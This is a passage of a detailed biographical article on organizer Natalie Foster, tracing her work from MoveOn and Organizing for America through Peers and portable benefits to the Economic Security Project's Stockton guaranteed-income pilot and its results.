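# Natalie Foster: from digital organizing to the Economic Security Project

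## Digital organizing: from the Sierra Club to Organizing for America and Rebuild the Dream

Natalie Foster is an American political organizer and advocate. She is president and co-founder of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income (regular cash payments with no conditions on work or spending) and against monopoly power. Before that, she spent about ten years working on environmental and Democratic campaigns, increasingly online. From 2009 to 2010 she ran the digital side of Organizing for America (OFA), the project that took over Barack Obama's 2008 supporter network. She came to economic policy as a campaigner rather than an academic economist, having gone straight into campaign work after earning a bachelor's degree from Pepperdine University in 2001.

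| Start | Organization | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Green Corps | Field organizer |
| 2002 | Sierra Club | Regional representative |
| 2006 | MoveOn.org Political Action | Deputy organizing director |
| December 2007 | Sierra Club | National director of online organizing |
| Spring 2009 | Democratic National Committee and OFA | New media director |
| Late 2010 | Rebuild the Dream | Co-founder and chief executive |
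| 2013 | Peers | Co-founder |
| 2015 | Institute for the Future | Fellow |
| 2016 | Economic Security Project | Co-founder, now president |

Foster's official biographies mostly leave out dates, and the order in which they list her jobs can mislead. Aspen Ideas' *Natalie Foster* mentions the Sierra Club's first digital department before MoveOn.org, which suggests that she built the department first. According to a news report from the spring of 2009, ClickZ's *New Head of Digital for DNC Navigates Uncharted Territory*, she worked at MoveOn.org, then held the Sierra Club's online organizing post, and then joined the Democratic National Committee (DNC). Her title at the DNC was new media director, though later biographies call the same job "digital director". For the last entries, the date for Peers comes from Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Natalie Foster*. Chris Hughes, who founded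 the Economic Security Project with Foster and Dorian Warren, gave the 2016 date for the project in an interview excerpted on the Obama Presidency Oral History's *Natalie Foster* page.

### How digital organizing works

Digital organizing means using email, websites, text messages and social media to recruit people and get them to act together, online and in person. Mass emailing, by contrast, ends when the recipient reads the message or gives money. Field organizing has the same goal as digital organizing, but it starts in a particular place, with door-knocking, phone banks and house meetings, while a digital organizer starts with a list of addresses and tries to get the people on it to those meetings. Obama's 2008 staff saw their work this way. "There was never anything online that was there for online's sake," said Joe Rospars, the campaign's new media director, according to Good Authority,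 a political science site.

Foster started in field organizing, with a year at Green Corps, a training school for environmental organizers. She then spent about four years as a regional representative for the Sierra Club, one of the larger American environmental groups. In 2006 she moved to MoveOn.org, which had the largest email list on the American left. David Karpf interviewed her about MoveOn for *The MoveOn Effect*, a 2009 paper from his doctoral research. He gives her title as deputy field network director and says she stayed until 2008, which differs slightly from ClickZ's account. His paper is also a good guide to MoveOn's method.

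Digital organizing starts with building a list. During the Clinton–Lewinsky affair, Joan Blades and Wes Boyd, a couple who had made their money in software, put up a web petition asking Congress to censure the president and move on. About 100,000 people signed within a week, and 500,000 eventually did. Congress ignored the petition, but Blades and Boyd now had the signers' email addresses and could ask them for something else. Unlike letters, extra emails cost almost nothing to send, so their group, MoveOn, had no reason to keep its list small. It counted everyone who received its emails as a member. It also had to find roughly 500,000 new addresses a year just to replace those lost when people unsubscribed or their addresses lapsed.

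Staff then write several versions of an appeal, with different ways of framing the issue and different requests, and test each on a small part of the list. They compare how many people open each message and how many click through to act, and send the full list only a version that does well. Karpf thought this came close to a randomized experiment. Because the test is on members, a high click rate is evidence that supporters like a message but not of how a legislator will take it.

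The first request was small, usually a signature. A member who signed might then be asked for $25 to put a particular advertisement on television, in one case an advertisement that other members had made and voted for. A bigger request was to host a phone party, where guests downloaded a list of voters in a contested state and called them on their own cell phones from the host's living room. About 250 local councils, each with at least four active members who planned local events, were at the top of what Karpf calls the ladder of engagement. Many members never climbed the ladder, and Karpf noted that some did not know they counted as members.

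MoveOn ran all this with 19 full-time staff in July 2008 and had a rule against opening offices. Foster explained to Karpf that "if there are no offices, there's no water cooler talk." She said that offices lead to satellite offices and leave some organizers on the periphery.

At the end of 2007, Foster returned to the Sierra Club, the kind of organization that Karpf expected MoveOn to damage. It worked on one set of issues, had grown in the era of direct mail, and had a 133-page manual just for deciding which candidates to endorse. Her biographies credit her with building its first digital department. She worked there for about sixteen months before the Democratic Party hired her.

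### Organizing for America

OFA was a project of the Democratic National Committee. Its main asset was the Obama campaign's email list, which ClickZ put at some 13 million addresses. *Obama's Organizing Chief*, in The Nation, put it at about 14 million by June 2009. Nobody had tried to maintain a campaign list that large and use it to pass laws. According to ClickZ, as many as five people were said to have turned the job down before Foster took it at the end of March 2009. Her predecessor, Josh McConaha, called it "sort of a no win situation", because everyone would compare the results with the campaign's. Zephyr Teachout, a Democratic consultant, had already predicted that OFA would fail. She argued that a president does not stir the feeling of conflict that a candidate does, and that the party would do better to give the data to local groups and let them experiment.

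Foster told ClickZ that she was hiring designers, video makers and email writers, and that she planned online advertising and more work on Twitter, Facebook and BlackPlanet, a social network for Black Americans. *Democratic National Committee* (2011), a staff list drawn up soon after she left, gives an idea of the resulting department, with email campaigners, a manager for social networking and mobile phones, an outreach manager and the head of an "innovations lab". *Natalie Foster*, a later biography from Personal Democracy Forum, describes her team as responsible for the president's message and fundraising by email, phone and social media.

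Foster led one department of OFA. Mitch Stewart directed the organization, with Jeremy Bird as his deputy, and both came from field organizing. Organizing for America's *OFA 2010 Community Organizer Manual* (2010) reflects that emphasis, with 27 of its 144 pages on new media and most of the rest on volunteer teams, canvassing, phone banks and voter data. It taught volunteers that live contact with a neighbor persuades voters better than any recorded or automated message. The results of the health care campaign were therefore the work of a large organization, in which Foster's department wrote to supporters and built the online tools they used.

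### The health care campaign

In March 2011, a year after Obama signed the Affordable Care Act, Foster published the best single account of that campaign, a *Huffington Post* article written with Ben Brandzel, who had directed campaigns and fundraising in her department. They describe a three-part strategy.

Organizing for America tried to keep the 2008 campaign's local structure alive with far less money. Volunteers took over a role that paid staff had filled in 2008, gave it at least 15 hours a week, and recruited neighborhood teams, each responsible for a local target such as a number of conversations with voters. More than 1.2 million people who had not signed up during the election took some action on health care, and 181,742 volunteers reported their first action offline. If the same people are in both counts, these figures suggest that about one in seven new activists did something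 in person.

OFA also worked to answer false claims about the health care bill, such as the "death panels" that its opponents said would ration care. It counted 2.8 million calls to voters, 457,720 letters to newspapers and more than 33,000 public events. OFA also pressed Congress, with over 1.5 million calls from constituents in eleven months, 360,220 letters, and 32,048 supporters at 410 town hall meetings in August 2009 alone.

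In the last ten days before the final House vote in March 2010, OFA's staff picked their targets using information from the Democratic leadership in Congress, an OFA official told The Nation that month. More than 120,000 supporters then called other Obama supporters in key districts to stir up enthusiasm. OFA worked through local people because congressional offices, swamped with automated calls from elsewhere, pay more attention to their own voters. OFA aides counted over 500,000 calls to Congress and some 1,200 events in the ten days.

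Brian Baird, a Democrat from Washington State, had voted against the bill the first time. On the Friday before the final vote, his office received 1,720 calls in favor from voters in his district. He announced his support hours before the House voted, and his office said the calls were a major factor. Half a million calls spread evenly over 435 districts would come to about 1,150 per district over the ten days. Baird's office received about 50 percent more than that in one day, which suggests that the targeting worked.

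This is still weak evidence that the calls changed Baird's vote. He was retiring and had less to fear from voters than most members. Obama had also met with him privately about the bill, Baird's only meeting with a president in twelve years in the House. Foster and Brandzel offer two more cases. Mike Doyle of Pennsylvania told the House about a call from a 91-year-old woman in Pittsburgh, who turned out to be an OFA volunteer. Bob Etheridge of North Carolina announced his yes vote on the day that supporters marched 10,000 personal stories to his office. In all three cases the contact came before the announcement, but nobody can say how the men would have voted without it. Testing that would require comparing them with similar members whose constituents did not call, and OFA had no reason to leave any promising target alone. Karpf had warned a year earlier that political science had no reliable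 way to measure how petitions and house parties affect legislative votes. The totals are best read as OFA's own counts of its effort.

### The argument over "Obama's lost army"

The sharpest criticism of OFA concerns a decision that Obama's advisers made before Foster arrived. Micah Sifry, a writer on technology and politics, described it in *Obama's Lost Army* (The New Republic, 2017), drawing on internal emails. In the summer of 2008, Christopher Edley, a law professor advising the campaign, and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, proposed an independent organization of Obama's supporters that would back the president but also help shape his agenda. Paul Tewes, who was running the DNC for Obama, objected that it would compete with the party. In late December, David Plouffe, the campaign manager, and a few senior colleagues put the whole network inside the DNC, with Obama's approval. Yet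 of the 550,000 supporters who answered a survey that November, 68 percent wanted to help elect state and local candidates, and more than 50,000 wanted to run for office.

Sifry thought this turned a movement into a mailing list. He wrote that the party dismantled the self-organizing tools on My.BarackObama, the campaign's social network, within a year, used the list to sell coffee mugs, and could raise "only 300,000 phone calls to Congress" at the peak of the health care fight. Veterans of the 2008 new media team agreed with him about the decision. One of them, Shant Mesrobian, says in GOOD's *How The Cool Kids Killed Obama’s Grassroots Movement* that an independent OFA "could have been different".

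People inside OFA had been answering such charges for years. In December 2010, a former Obama staff member complained in the *Washington Post* that the White House had sidelined its volunteers. An unpaid OFA organizer replied in Eclectablog's *The view from the OFA grassroots sidelines* (2010) that the volunteers had been "anything but" sidelined. Foster and Brandzel granted that critics had made "quite valid points" about mistakes, without saying which, and credited the volunteers for the campaign. Bird told Sifry that nobody had shown the OFA team the plan for an independent group.

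The defenders are more convincing about how active OFA was. Sifry gives no period for his 300,000 calls, and OFA's own total was five times that. The 2010 manual also still had eight pages on My.BarackObama, so volunteers were using the site, whatever features it had lost. But Sifry's main complaint was about who decided what the network was for, and the evidence from 2009 supports him. In June 2009, Stewart said OFA would promote broad principles and leave the details of the health bill to Congress. Asked which issues came next, Foster told ClickZ, "A lot of that's up to the President." *The Nation* reported that the White House largely kept OFA from pressing wavering Democrats for parts of the health care fight.

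An independent group might have done better by pushing for a stronger bill, or worse by splitting Obama's supporters over one. *Barack Obama, Organizing for Action, and Executive-Centered Partisanship* (2017) recounts how Obama's team moved the network out of the party after the 2012 election and turned it into a nonprofit, Organizing for Action. The group still worked for the president's second-term goals.

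### Rebuild the Dream

Foster left OFA late in 2010, after midterm elections in which the Democrats lost 63 seats in the House. Much of the credit went to the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that had filled town hall meetings the summer before. Van Jones, Obama's green jobs adviser in 2009, wanted an organization that would give people hurt by the financial crisis a different explanation of what had happened. He had already teamed up with Billy Wimsatt, a political organizer, and needed someone who understood digital organizing to run the organization. Foster recalls in *We Made This Economy, and We Can Remake It*, an excerpt from her 2024 book, that she did not hesitate. She became chief executive, and Jones was president and the public face.

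Rebuild the Dream helped organize rallies in February 2011 in support of union protests in Wisconsin and Ohio, and formally launched that June. MoveOn and several labor unions backed it, according to The Nation's *Van Jones Returns, Launches Liberal Alternative to The Tea Party*. In a June 23 email to supporters, Foster wrote, "We want to inspire a swarm, not build an empire." She saw the group's role as connecting existing groups and giving them a common story.

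Its main project that summer was the Contract for the American Dream, a ten-point economic program that supporters wrote together. People proposed ideas on a website and at house meetings in July, and rated one another's proposals. The contract included Medicare for all, protection for Social Security, an end to the wars, and higher taxes on the rich to pay for infrastructure, education and jobs. MoveOn and United for a Fair Economy, which campaigns against inequality, were partners. Starting in August, supporters took the finished contract to members of Congress who were home for the recess.

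Sources differ on how many people took part. Foster writes in her book that more than 131,000 people wrote and rated 25,904 ideas, and that over 300,000 endorsed the result. Uprising Radio's *Hundreds of Thousands Draft a New Contract for the American Dream* (2011), from mid-August, reported 130,000 contributors, 1,600 house meetings and nearly 250,000 signers. The signature counts may differ only because people kept signing. The house meeting counts are harder to reconcile, because TriplePundit (2011) reported only 800 a month later. Membership is even less clear. Jones put it at 127,000 at the end of July, while Foster recalls half a million by the end of the summer, and following MoveOn's example, "member" could mean little more than an address on a list.

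The group could move quickly. In late July 2011, the federal government was days from a possible default because Congress had not raised the debt ceiling. Nathan Woodhull, who had led the innovations lab in Foster's old department, noticed that the communications company Twilio had just released a tool for making phone calls from a web browser. He contacted Foster on the Wednesday, and by the end of the day they had built Call for the Dream, a website that found a visitor's representatives and connected the call. Business Wire's announcement, *"Call for the Dream" Built in Less Than 24 Hours*, does not include the number of calls people made through the site.

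Some on the left doubted that any of this amounted to a movement. Black Agenda Report asked whether it was only a corporate branding exercise with good music and a smart website. Rebuild the Dream had invited the question by describing the American Dream Movement as a "meta-brand" in the Twilio announcement. The Contract did draw on suggestions from a great many people, which a branding exercise does not need. But the Tea Party had achieved far more than a list of signatures. It had its own candidates and had just helped to win an election.

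That year Foster also worked with Heather McGhee, then at the think tank Demos, on a slideshow that members could present in church basements and living rooms. Its argument was that the economy was something people had built through a series of choices, like a house, rather than something that happened to them, like the weather. In most of her earlier jobs Foster had mobilized people behind a program that others had written, but now she was arguing about economics herself.

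According to Voices from the Frontlines' *Van Jones of Rebuild the Dream* (2012), by July 2012 the group was campaigning to relieve student debt, protect public employees and hold Wall Street banks accountable. Jones was still its president when he began co-hosting CNN's *Crossfire*. The group's later website put changing the culture ahead of changing the law. Foster had moved on by then, and in 2013 she co-founded Peers, an organization for people who earned money through online platforms.

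## The sharing economy and portable benefits: Peers and the fellowships

Foster founded Peers to support what people then called the sharing economy, meaning online markets where people rent or sell the use of their homes, cars, goods and time. She used the term more loosely at the launch in 2013, telling Next City that it meant people "coming together person-to-person and exchanging goods, time, money, homes, skills," and "in a way that is inspiring." She said she had been less focused on which companies qualified.

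By that definition, a neighborhood tool library, a spare room on Airbnb and full-time driving for Lyft are all sharing. In a tool library, neighbors lend out drills and ladders for free. An Airbnb host rents a room to a stranger, and the company takes a commission. The host's neighbors may not want to live beside a hotel, and the city may want to collect hotel tax. A full-time Lyft driver sells labor and has to worry about pay, accidents and running out of work. Lending tools requires no new laws, but renting out rooms and driving for Lyft raise disputes about zoning and employment law.

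In *Debating the Sharing Economy*, Schor (2014) thought a solid definition of the sharing economy was nearly impossible. Schor, a sociologist who had studied sharing projects for more than three years, asked a few of the people behind them why the errands site TaskRabbit counted as sharing and Amazon's online labor market did not. They said the platforms and the press decided. Schor thought many organizations wanted the label because people think well of sharing. The label became contested largely because a company fighting a city over its rules could use it to draw on the goodwill people feel toward a tool library.

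### How Peers began

Peers opened on July 31, 2013, with Foster as executive director. Sustainable Brands' *Peering Into the Future* gives July 15, but news reports from the week of the launch support July 31. The idea started at Airbnb. Associations Now's *Share and Share-Alike* (2013) names Douglas Atkin, Airbnb's head of community, as Foster's co-founder. Airbnb hired Purpose, a consulting firm that designs social movements, to help plan the organization, and Purpose brought in Foster.

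Atkin had announced Peers in a speech at a technology conference in London earlier that summer. Slee (2013) reprinted the whole speech in *Why The Sharing Economy Isn't*, with objections after nearly every paragraph. Atkin promised "a new kind of union for a new kind of economy" and said that it would be neither a trade association nor a lobbying group.

Peers had 22 partners at launch, including Airbnb, Lyft and TaskRabbit, according to Salon's *Who owns the sharing economy?* (2013). Slee counted 40 a few weeks later. A handful were nonprofits. Together, the partners had raised over $600 million from investors, about two-thirds of it by Airbnb, Lyft and the textbook rental company Chegg. The partners promoted Peers to their users. Foster said that none of them funded Peers, and that its money came mostly from foundations and "mission-aligned independent donors." She acknowledged to Salon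 that these donors included investors and executives of sharing economy start-ups, and that the idea went back to seed money from Airbnb. She would not say how much Peers had raised.

Foster also said at the launch that Peers would not focus on lobbying, but one of the three aims she gave in Shareable's *Supporting the Sharing Economy* was to "protect" sharing through policy campaigns, alongside making it mainstream and helping it grow. Peers went on to do what most people would call lobbying, though it relied on volunteers to visit lawmakers. It supplied petitions, and its members delivered them. Skift's *NY State Senator Responds to Airbnb Lobbying Group* (2013) reported that members were visiting the offices of New York state legislators by December 2013. Peers was also collecting donations for an advertisement asking the state to legalize more Airbnb rentals.

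### Dinners, petitions and one campaign in Michigan

The first big project was a series of 120 potluck dinners that members held in 92 cities in October 2013. Strangers at the dinners talked about how they used sharing services and what they might do locally.

Foster liked to cite the campaign in Grand Rapids, Michigan. The City Commission planned an October 22 vote on whether to make it illegal to advertise a room on sites like Airbnb without a business license and permit. After residents objected, the commission postponed the vote and called a public hearing. Erica Curry Van Ee and her husband Brian then started a petition with Peers. The petition asked the commission to delay the vote and appoint a study committee, as she explained in The Rapidian's *Airbnb hosts face challenge with City Commission*. More than 1,000 people signed in five days.

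At the hearing on November 12, the mayor said the debate was perhaps the city's liveliest since the one over urban chickens. Michigan Public's *Grand Rapids looks to regulate increasingly popular ‘couch surfing’ rentals* (2013) quotes a resident of 25 years who feared that her historic neighborhood would become a hotel district. An Airbnb host replied that nobody could find a single complaint in three years. A week later, the commission dropped the advertising ban and set up a task force, according to FOX 17's *City Leaders Strike Down Ban on Advertising Short-Term Room Rentals* (2013).

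Foster said that the petitioners had "won," and they did get what they asked for, but the rules that followed in August 2014 were less generous. Owners could rent out one room in a home they lived in, to no more than two adults, after notifying neighbors within 300 feet. Owners also had to pass police and fire inspections and pay $301 a year. The city offered 200 licenses a year and issued 13 in the first year, according to Rapid Growth's *Status of the sharing economy*. Van Ee was grateful that the city had "opened the door" but soon campaigned again for looser rules.

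New York was a much larger fight. State law barred people from renting out an apartment for less than 30 days unless a permanent resident was there, and the attorney general had subpoenaed Airbnb's records on 15,000 hosts. Mishelle Farer, a military veteran who rented out a room in Brooklyn to pay for a degree, launched a Peers petition to change the law. It had over 230,000 signatures by early December, according to Hempel (2013), in *Behind Airbnb's legal fights, grassroots activism*. But Skift noticed that almost all the host stories Peers published for the campaign described rentals the law already allowed. The hosts with the most at stake were in a different position, as the top 40 in New York had grossed $35 million in three years, Hempel reported.

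Most of Peers' members probably came from the petition. Like MoveOn, Peers counted anyone on its mailing list as a member. Foster recalled about 18,000 members at the time of the dinners, and Hempel reported 216,000 two months later. A year after that, the figure was only about 250,000.

### Foster's argument for Peers

Foster never set out her case in one place, but her interviews from 2013 and 2014 add up to an argument with five premises:

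1. Washington was stuck, and people were already building a better economy without it. Her example for Shareable was her parents' small town in Kansas, which lost its only general store and raised the money to open a locally owned one.
2. Babysitting cooperatives, time banks, home rentals and shared cars are parts of one movement, though the people in them do not see it that way. Peers would be "that container," she told Next City.
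3. Lawmakers wrote the existing rules for centralized businesses, which leaves much of this activity in a legal gray area. Cities need to update them.
4. Lawmakers should hear from the people who use the platforms, instead of hearing about them from lobbyists and entrepreneurs.
5. The new services expand the market. In Horowitz, in *Can sharing bring us together?*, the founder of the Freelancers Union asked Foster about cab drivers who were losing their living. Foster answered that there was room for "cab drivers and ride-sharing moms."

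Schor's team found some evidence for the claim about expanding markets, in that Airbnb users were taking more trips. They also found that cheap rides drew some people off public transportation. The extra travel undercuts another of Foster's claims, that sharing was good for the climate. As Schor pointed out, companies cannot create new economic activity and cut emissions at the same time.

Grouping co-ops with platforms is the weaker part. Unlike the people in Kansas, who owned their store, Airbnb's hosts do not own the company. Peers could speak for users and keep the platforms as partners only if both wanted the same things. They did when a city threatened to ban room rentals, but a driver and Lyft want different things when they divide a fare. *Sharing Economy Isn't Quite a Kick to Capitalism's Crotch* (2013) reports that when a reporter at one of the October dinners asked for a case in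 which Peers might disagree with a company like Lyft, the people at Peers declined to give one.

### The astroturfing dispute

Within weeks of the launch, Slee accused Peers of astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign that companies pay for or direct as a spontaneous movement of citizens. He pointed to its 40 partners, its undisclosed funding, its lack of local chapters and the executive director in place from day one. He wrote that wealthy backers were using the language of solidarity for financial gain, though he thought Foster meant well. Columbia Journalism Review called Peers "a fake grassroots organization." Next City mentioned in its launch-day article that Foster's husband helped run Scoot, a scooter rental company on Slee's list of partners.

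Foster replied that Peers took no company money and that its members would set its agenda. "We no longer live in a binary space of business versus the grassroots," she said, in remarks that Associations Now reprinted. Next City's *Who Owns the Sharing Economy* similarly argued that a campaign can both serve companies and be a real popular cause.

Her answer about money is not very reassuring, because an investor in Airbnb gains from a change in the law just as Airbnb does. Without names or amounts, outsiders could not tell how much of the budget came from such investors. Airbnb had also helped to start the organization, and the known campaigns in California, Seattle and New York all asked for what the companies wanted. But Van Ee and her neighbors were real people with their own reasons to object. "Corporate grassroots lobbying" may be the better term. Luke Yates uses it in a study of Airbnb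 to describe how platform companies select and mobilize their users. The University of Manchester's *How platform businesses mobilize their users and allies* (2023) summarizes the study.

### From advocacy to services

By May 2014 Foster was more cautious. She said in HuffPost's *Q&A* that cities would have to deal with housing and countries with inequality, and that "the sharing economy can't solve that." That September, Shelby Clark replaced her as executive director. Clark had founded RelayRides, a car rental platform and one of Peers' partners, and stayed on its board. Shareable described the change as a shift from advocating for platform owners to supporting the people who worked through the platforms.

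Peers had run focus groups over the summer. Clark said in Shareable's *The New Peers* that many participants relied on their platform income and wanted to know which platforms paid and how to handle taxes and legal problems. The new website let workers rate platforms, compare earnings and find services such as tax help. Peers also began selling two products of its own. One cost $19.99 a month and let Bay Area drivers borrow a Prius for up to four weeks if their car was in an accident. The other cost $36 a month and gave home-sharers up to $1 million in liability coverage.

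According to Wired's *The Sharing-Economy PR Stunt That Turned Into a Real Business* (2014), Peers split on December 12, 2014, into a business run by Clark and a nonprofit, the Peers Foundation. Foster stayed on the board of the foundation, which had no director yet and no settled agenda. In the magazine's view, the original Peers had confused the workers' interests with the companies'. The new Peers was still reluctant to take sides. When asked about Uber drivers who lost their accounts because of low ratings, Clark called the companies' power to act alone "concerning" but would not criticize the companies. Clark also declined to call Peers a union.

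The business raised venture capital and was preparing a portable benefits product by November 2015, according to BuzzFeed News' *Tech Companies Facing Lawsuits Search For Solutions For Gig Workers*. In July 2016, Clark, still its chief executive, wrote about the same idea for the Aspen Institute in *Friends with (Portable) Benefits* (Clark, 2016).

### Portable benefits

In 2015 Foster became a fellow at the Institute for the Future, a California research organization. That year she and Lenny Mendonca, a retired McKinsey director, brought together technology companies, unions and policy experts who disagreed about gig work. The result was a public letter in November, "Common Ground for Independent Workers," with about 40 signers. They included Andy Stern, a former president of the Service Employees International Union, as well as Lyft and the cleaning company Handy, both facing lawsuits from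 workers who said they were employees. According to OnLabor's *Gig News*, the letter took no position on who was an employee. It called for protections that workers could carry from job to job.

In the *Portable Benefits Resource Guide*, Foster, Nelson and Reder (2016) explain why Americans lack such protections. In the mid-twentieth century, the big carmakers and their union agreed to tie benefits to the employer, and unions elsewhere followed instead of waiting for the government to act. Legislators later wrote much of this into law. As a result, employees generally have a right to a minimum wage, overtime, unemployment insurance and compensation for injuries at work, while independent contractors generally do not. A company that voluntarily gives contractors benefits takes a risk, because tax authorities count benefits as one sign that a worker is an employee.

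Under a portable scheme, the worker owns the account and each company pays in according to how much work it gets. For example, a hypothetical worker delivers groceries for 15 hours a week and cleans houses through another app for 10. At $1 an hour, the example rate Foster and colleagues use, the delivery company pays in $15 a week and the cleaning company $10, for a total of about $108 a month. If the worker gives up cleaning and starts driving, the account stays open and the ride company begins to pay. A basic health plan averaged roughly $250 a month in 2016, so a real scheme would need a higher rate or another source of money.

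New York already had something similar for one benefit, insurance against injuries at work. Passengers paid a 2.5 percent surcharge to the Black Car Fund, which covered more than 33,000 drivers, including those for Uber and Lyft. State law treated the drivers as the fund's employees for that purpose only.

### The Aspen guide and the objection to it

Foster wrote the guide as a fellow of the Aspen Institute's Future of Work Initiative, a bipartisan project under Senator Mark Warner and Mitch Daniels, the president of Purdue University. The initiative released the guide on July 13, 2016, according to Stride Health (2016), a benefits company that appears in it. Foster was also a fellow of New America California that year, though her biographies list no publication from it.

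Foster and her co-authors wanted a federal law but thought it was years away, so they suggested that cities and states experiment first. Their main proposal was the "Benefit Innovation Zone," where companies could pay for benefits for perhaps three or four years without the payments counting as evidence of employment. They also proposed a competition, with $3 million to $5 million from donors, to help five cities or states test their own ideas. They suggested working with existing providers, including Peers, which she had co-founded and her co-author Libby Reder had advised.

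Critics worried that portable benefits would entrench contractor status. Because employees are expensive, a company that can pay a dollar an hour toward benefits and get legal certainty that its workers are contractors has a reason to turn more jobs into contract work. In These Times' *When Labor Groups and Silicon Valley Capitalists Join Forces* attacked the 2015 letter on these lines, pointing out that the workers lacked protections because companies classed them as freelancers. Shannon Liss-Riordan, a lawyer who represented drivers in cases over their classification, called the letter's goal "admirable and important." But in CIO's *App companies propose new model for worker benefits* she warned that it should not give companies an excuse to evade existing law in the hope of a future safety net.

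Foster and her colleagues acknowledged that companies might seek this trade. They called it a design problem and wrote that the zones must not force workers to give up employment protections. If every company had to contribute for all its workers, including employees, it would save nothing on those benefits by switching to contractors. The guide lists this as the broadest option. The zones, which Foster and her colleagues wanted to try first, cover only nontraditional workers and let companies stay out, so the objection applies most strongly to them.

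Foster's *Designing Portable Benefits* (2019), a successor to the guide, gave the issue more weight. It treats worker classification, pay and the right to organize as separate problems that benefits alone cannot solve. Some labor advocates have since come to a similar view. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy's *Principles for Worker Centered Benefits* (2025) counts misclassification among the reasons workers lose benefits, and offers universal portable benefits as one way to reach more of them.

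Even a universal scheme of this kind receives contributions only when someone works. In October 2016, Foster hosted a conversation about universal basic income, which would go to people whether they worked or not. Her guests were Andy Stern, who had written a book in favor of it, and Elizabeth Rhodes, who was leading an experiment with it for the start-up investor Y Combinator.

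## Guaranteed income: the Economic Security Project

A guaranteed income is a regular, unconditional payment, often limited to people with low or middle incomes. A universal basic income (UBI) is also unconditional but goes to everyone, including the rich. People receive tax credits through their tax returns, and the main American credit for low-paid workers, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), goes only to people with earned income.

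The finances of Lucy Rincon, a single mother of three in California, illustrate the differences. *Facebook cofounder Chris Hughes has a $2.5 trillion plan* (Wartzman, 2019) reports that in 2018 she made about $9,000 as a part-time classroom aide and caregiver and received $5,900 in federal and state tax credits, which she qualified for because she had worked. A UBI of $1,000 a month would have given her $12,000 over the year, the same amount a millionaire would have received. A guaranteed income of $500 a month would have given the millionaire nothing and Rincon $6,000, about as much as her tax credits, but in monthly payments that continued if she lost both jobs. Rincon liked having to work for the credit. "Here, you've earned it," she said, comparing it with a welfare check.

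### The founding

Foster, Chris Hughes and Dorian Warren launched the Economic Security Project on December 8, 2016, a month after Donald Trump's election. They were its co-chairs and committed $10 million over two years, Basic Income News reported.

Foster knew how to run campaigns, and had come across UBI while looking for ways to protect workers from automation. Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook and the largest donor, had served on the board of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people in East Africa. He had also overseen My.BarackObama in 2008 and helped hand it over to Organizing for America, according to the catalogue notes for Obama Presidency Oral History's *Oral history interview with Christopher R. Hughes, 2021* (2021). So Foster had already spent more than a year running a network he helped build. Warren, a political scientist, came to the idea through Martin Luther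 King Jr., who called for a guaranteed income in his last book.

More than 100 people signed the Economic Security Project's founding text, *Statement of Belief, Signed by 100+ Leaders* (2016). They included Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, the former labor secretary Robert Reich, and Alicia Garza, a co-founder of Black Lives Matter. Some were Foster's former colleagues or allies, such as Jeremy Bird from Organizing for America and Andy Stern, the former union president. The statement said only that cash "might be" the best way to provide financial security and committed its signers to research and experiment, so both union leaders and libertarians from the Niskanen Center could sign it.

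The first six grants, worth just over half a million dollars in total, were similarly varied. They included economic modeling at the Roosevelt Institute, policy research at Niskanen, a defense of Alaska's yearly dividend to its residents, and GiveDirectly's basic income study in Kenya (Economic Security Project, 2016). Foster came to think that white papers were not enough. "It needs to move off of paper and into a city," she recalled in Denizen's *Guaranteed Income with Natalie Foster and Dorian Warren*, a podcast recorded in 2021. She described the organization's grants as research and development money, because charity could never pay for a national program.

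The founders had already formed a view of what the research would find. Their launch essay, Economic Security Project's *The time has come to design, develop, and organize for a Basic Income* (2016), called regular cash "a shockingly effective way to encourage work." They wanted the experiments to persuade people as well as to answer questions.

Foster's title later changed from co-chair to president. An undated staff list from Economic Security Project Action, a sister organization that campaigns for legislation, names her as a board member with the title "President and Founder" and places Taylor Jo Isenberg, the executive director, at the head of the staff. This suggests that Isenberg ran the organization day to day. Foster's documented work was mostly outside the organization, where she recruited a mayor, made the case to funders and spoke for the cause. She was still president in June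 2025, but by August 2026 the organization listed her only as a co-founder and board member.

### From pilots to policy

Foster described the method as "from pilots to policy." The organization first pays for a pilot, a temporary program for a small group, in a place where a local leader will defend it. While researchers collect data, some recipients tell reporters and politicians what the money has done for them. Other mayors and donors then start their own pilots. Finally, the organization presses Congress and the states for tax credits that pay cash, since only a government can afford to pay millions of people. Warren hoped recipients would also become voters who defended the policy, as retired people defend Social Security.

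The first place was Stockton, California, which had been through bankruptcy. Foster was talking to several cities in 2017 when she approached Stockton's young mayor, Michael Tubbs, who already knew the idea from King's book. That October she announced a $1 million grant in the Economic Security Project's *Why We're Investing in Mayor Tubbs and Stockton* (2017), writing that the campaign would need both data and stories. According to Penn SP2, the University of Pennsylvania's school of social policy, the whole $3 million budget came from donors, so the grant covered a third of it.

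### The Stockton results

The Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration, or SEED, began with letters to 4,200 randomly chosen households in neighborhoods where the median income was no higher than the city's median of $46,033, though individual households could earn more. The researchers, Stacia West and Amy Castro, received 478 valid applications and chose the recipients from those at random. The recipients were therefore a random sample of the people who answered the letter, and some residents had torn it up because they thought it was a scam.

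From February 2019, 125 people received $500 a month on a debit card. The organizers planned 18 months of payments but extended them to 24 during the pandemic. A control group of 200 other applicants answered the same surveys without getting the $500. According to *Preliminary Analysis* (West, Castro Baker and colleagues, 2021), 25 of the 125 formed a "storytelling cohort" who spoke publicly about the money, and the researchers kept this group's interviews separate from the rest.

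West and Castro (2023) published the full results in *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances, and Agency*. The first-year figures below cover the months before the pandemic, and the second-year figures cover the pandemic's first year.

| Measure | Recipients, year 1 | Control, year 1 | Recipients, year 2 | Control, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical monthly swing in income | 19% | 26% | 22% | 25% |
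| Psychological distress (10 to 50, lower is better) | 18.4 | 21.4 | 20.3 | 23.1 |
| Could cover a $400 emergency | about 50% | about 30% | about 50% | about 40% |
| Working, or caring for family at home | about 90% | about 80% | about 80% | about 70% |

In the first year, the differences in income swings, distress and emergency savings were statistically significant. On the distress scale, a score under 20 means a person is probably well. Recipients started at 21.3, in the range for a mild disorder, and fell below 20, while the control group barely changed.

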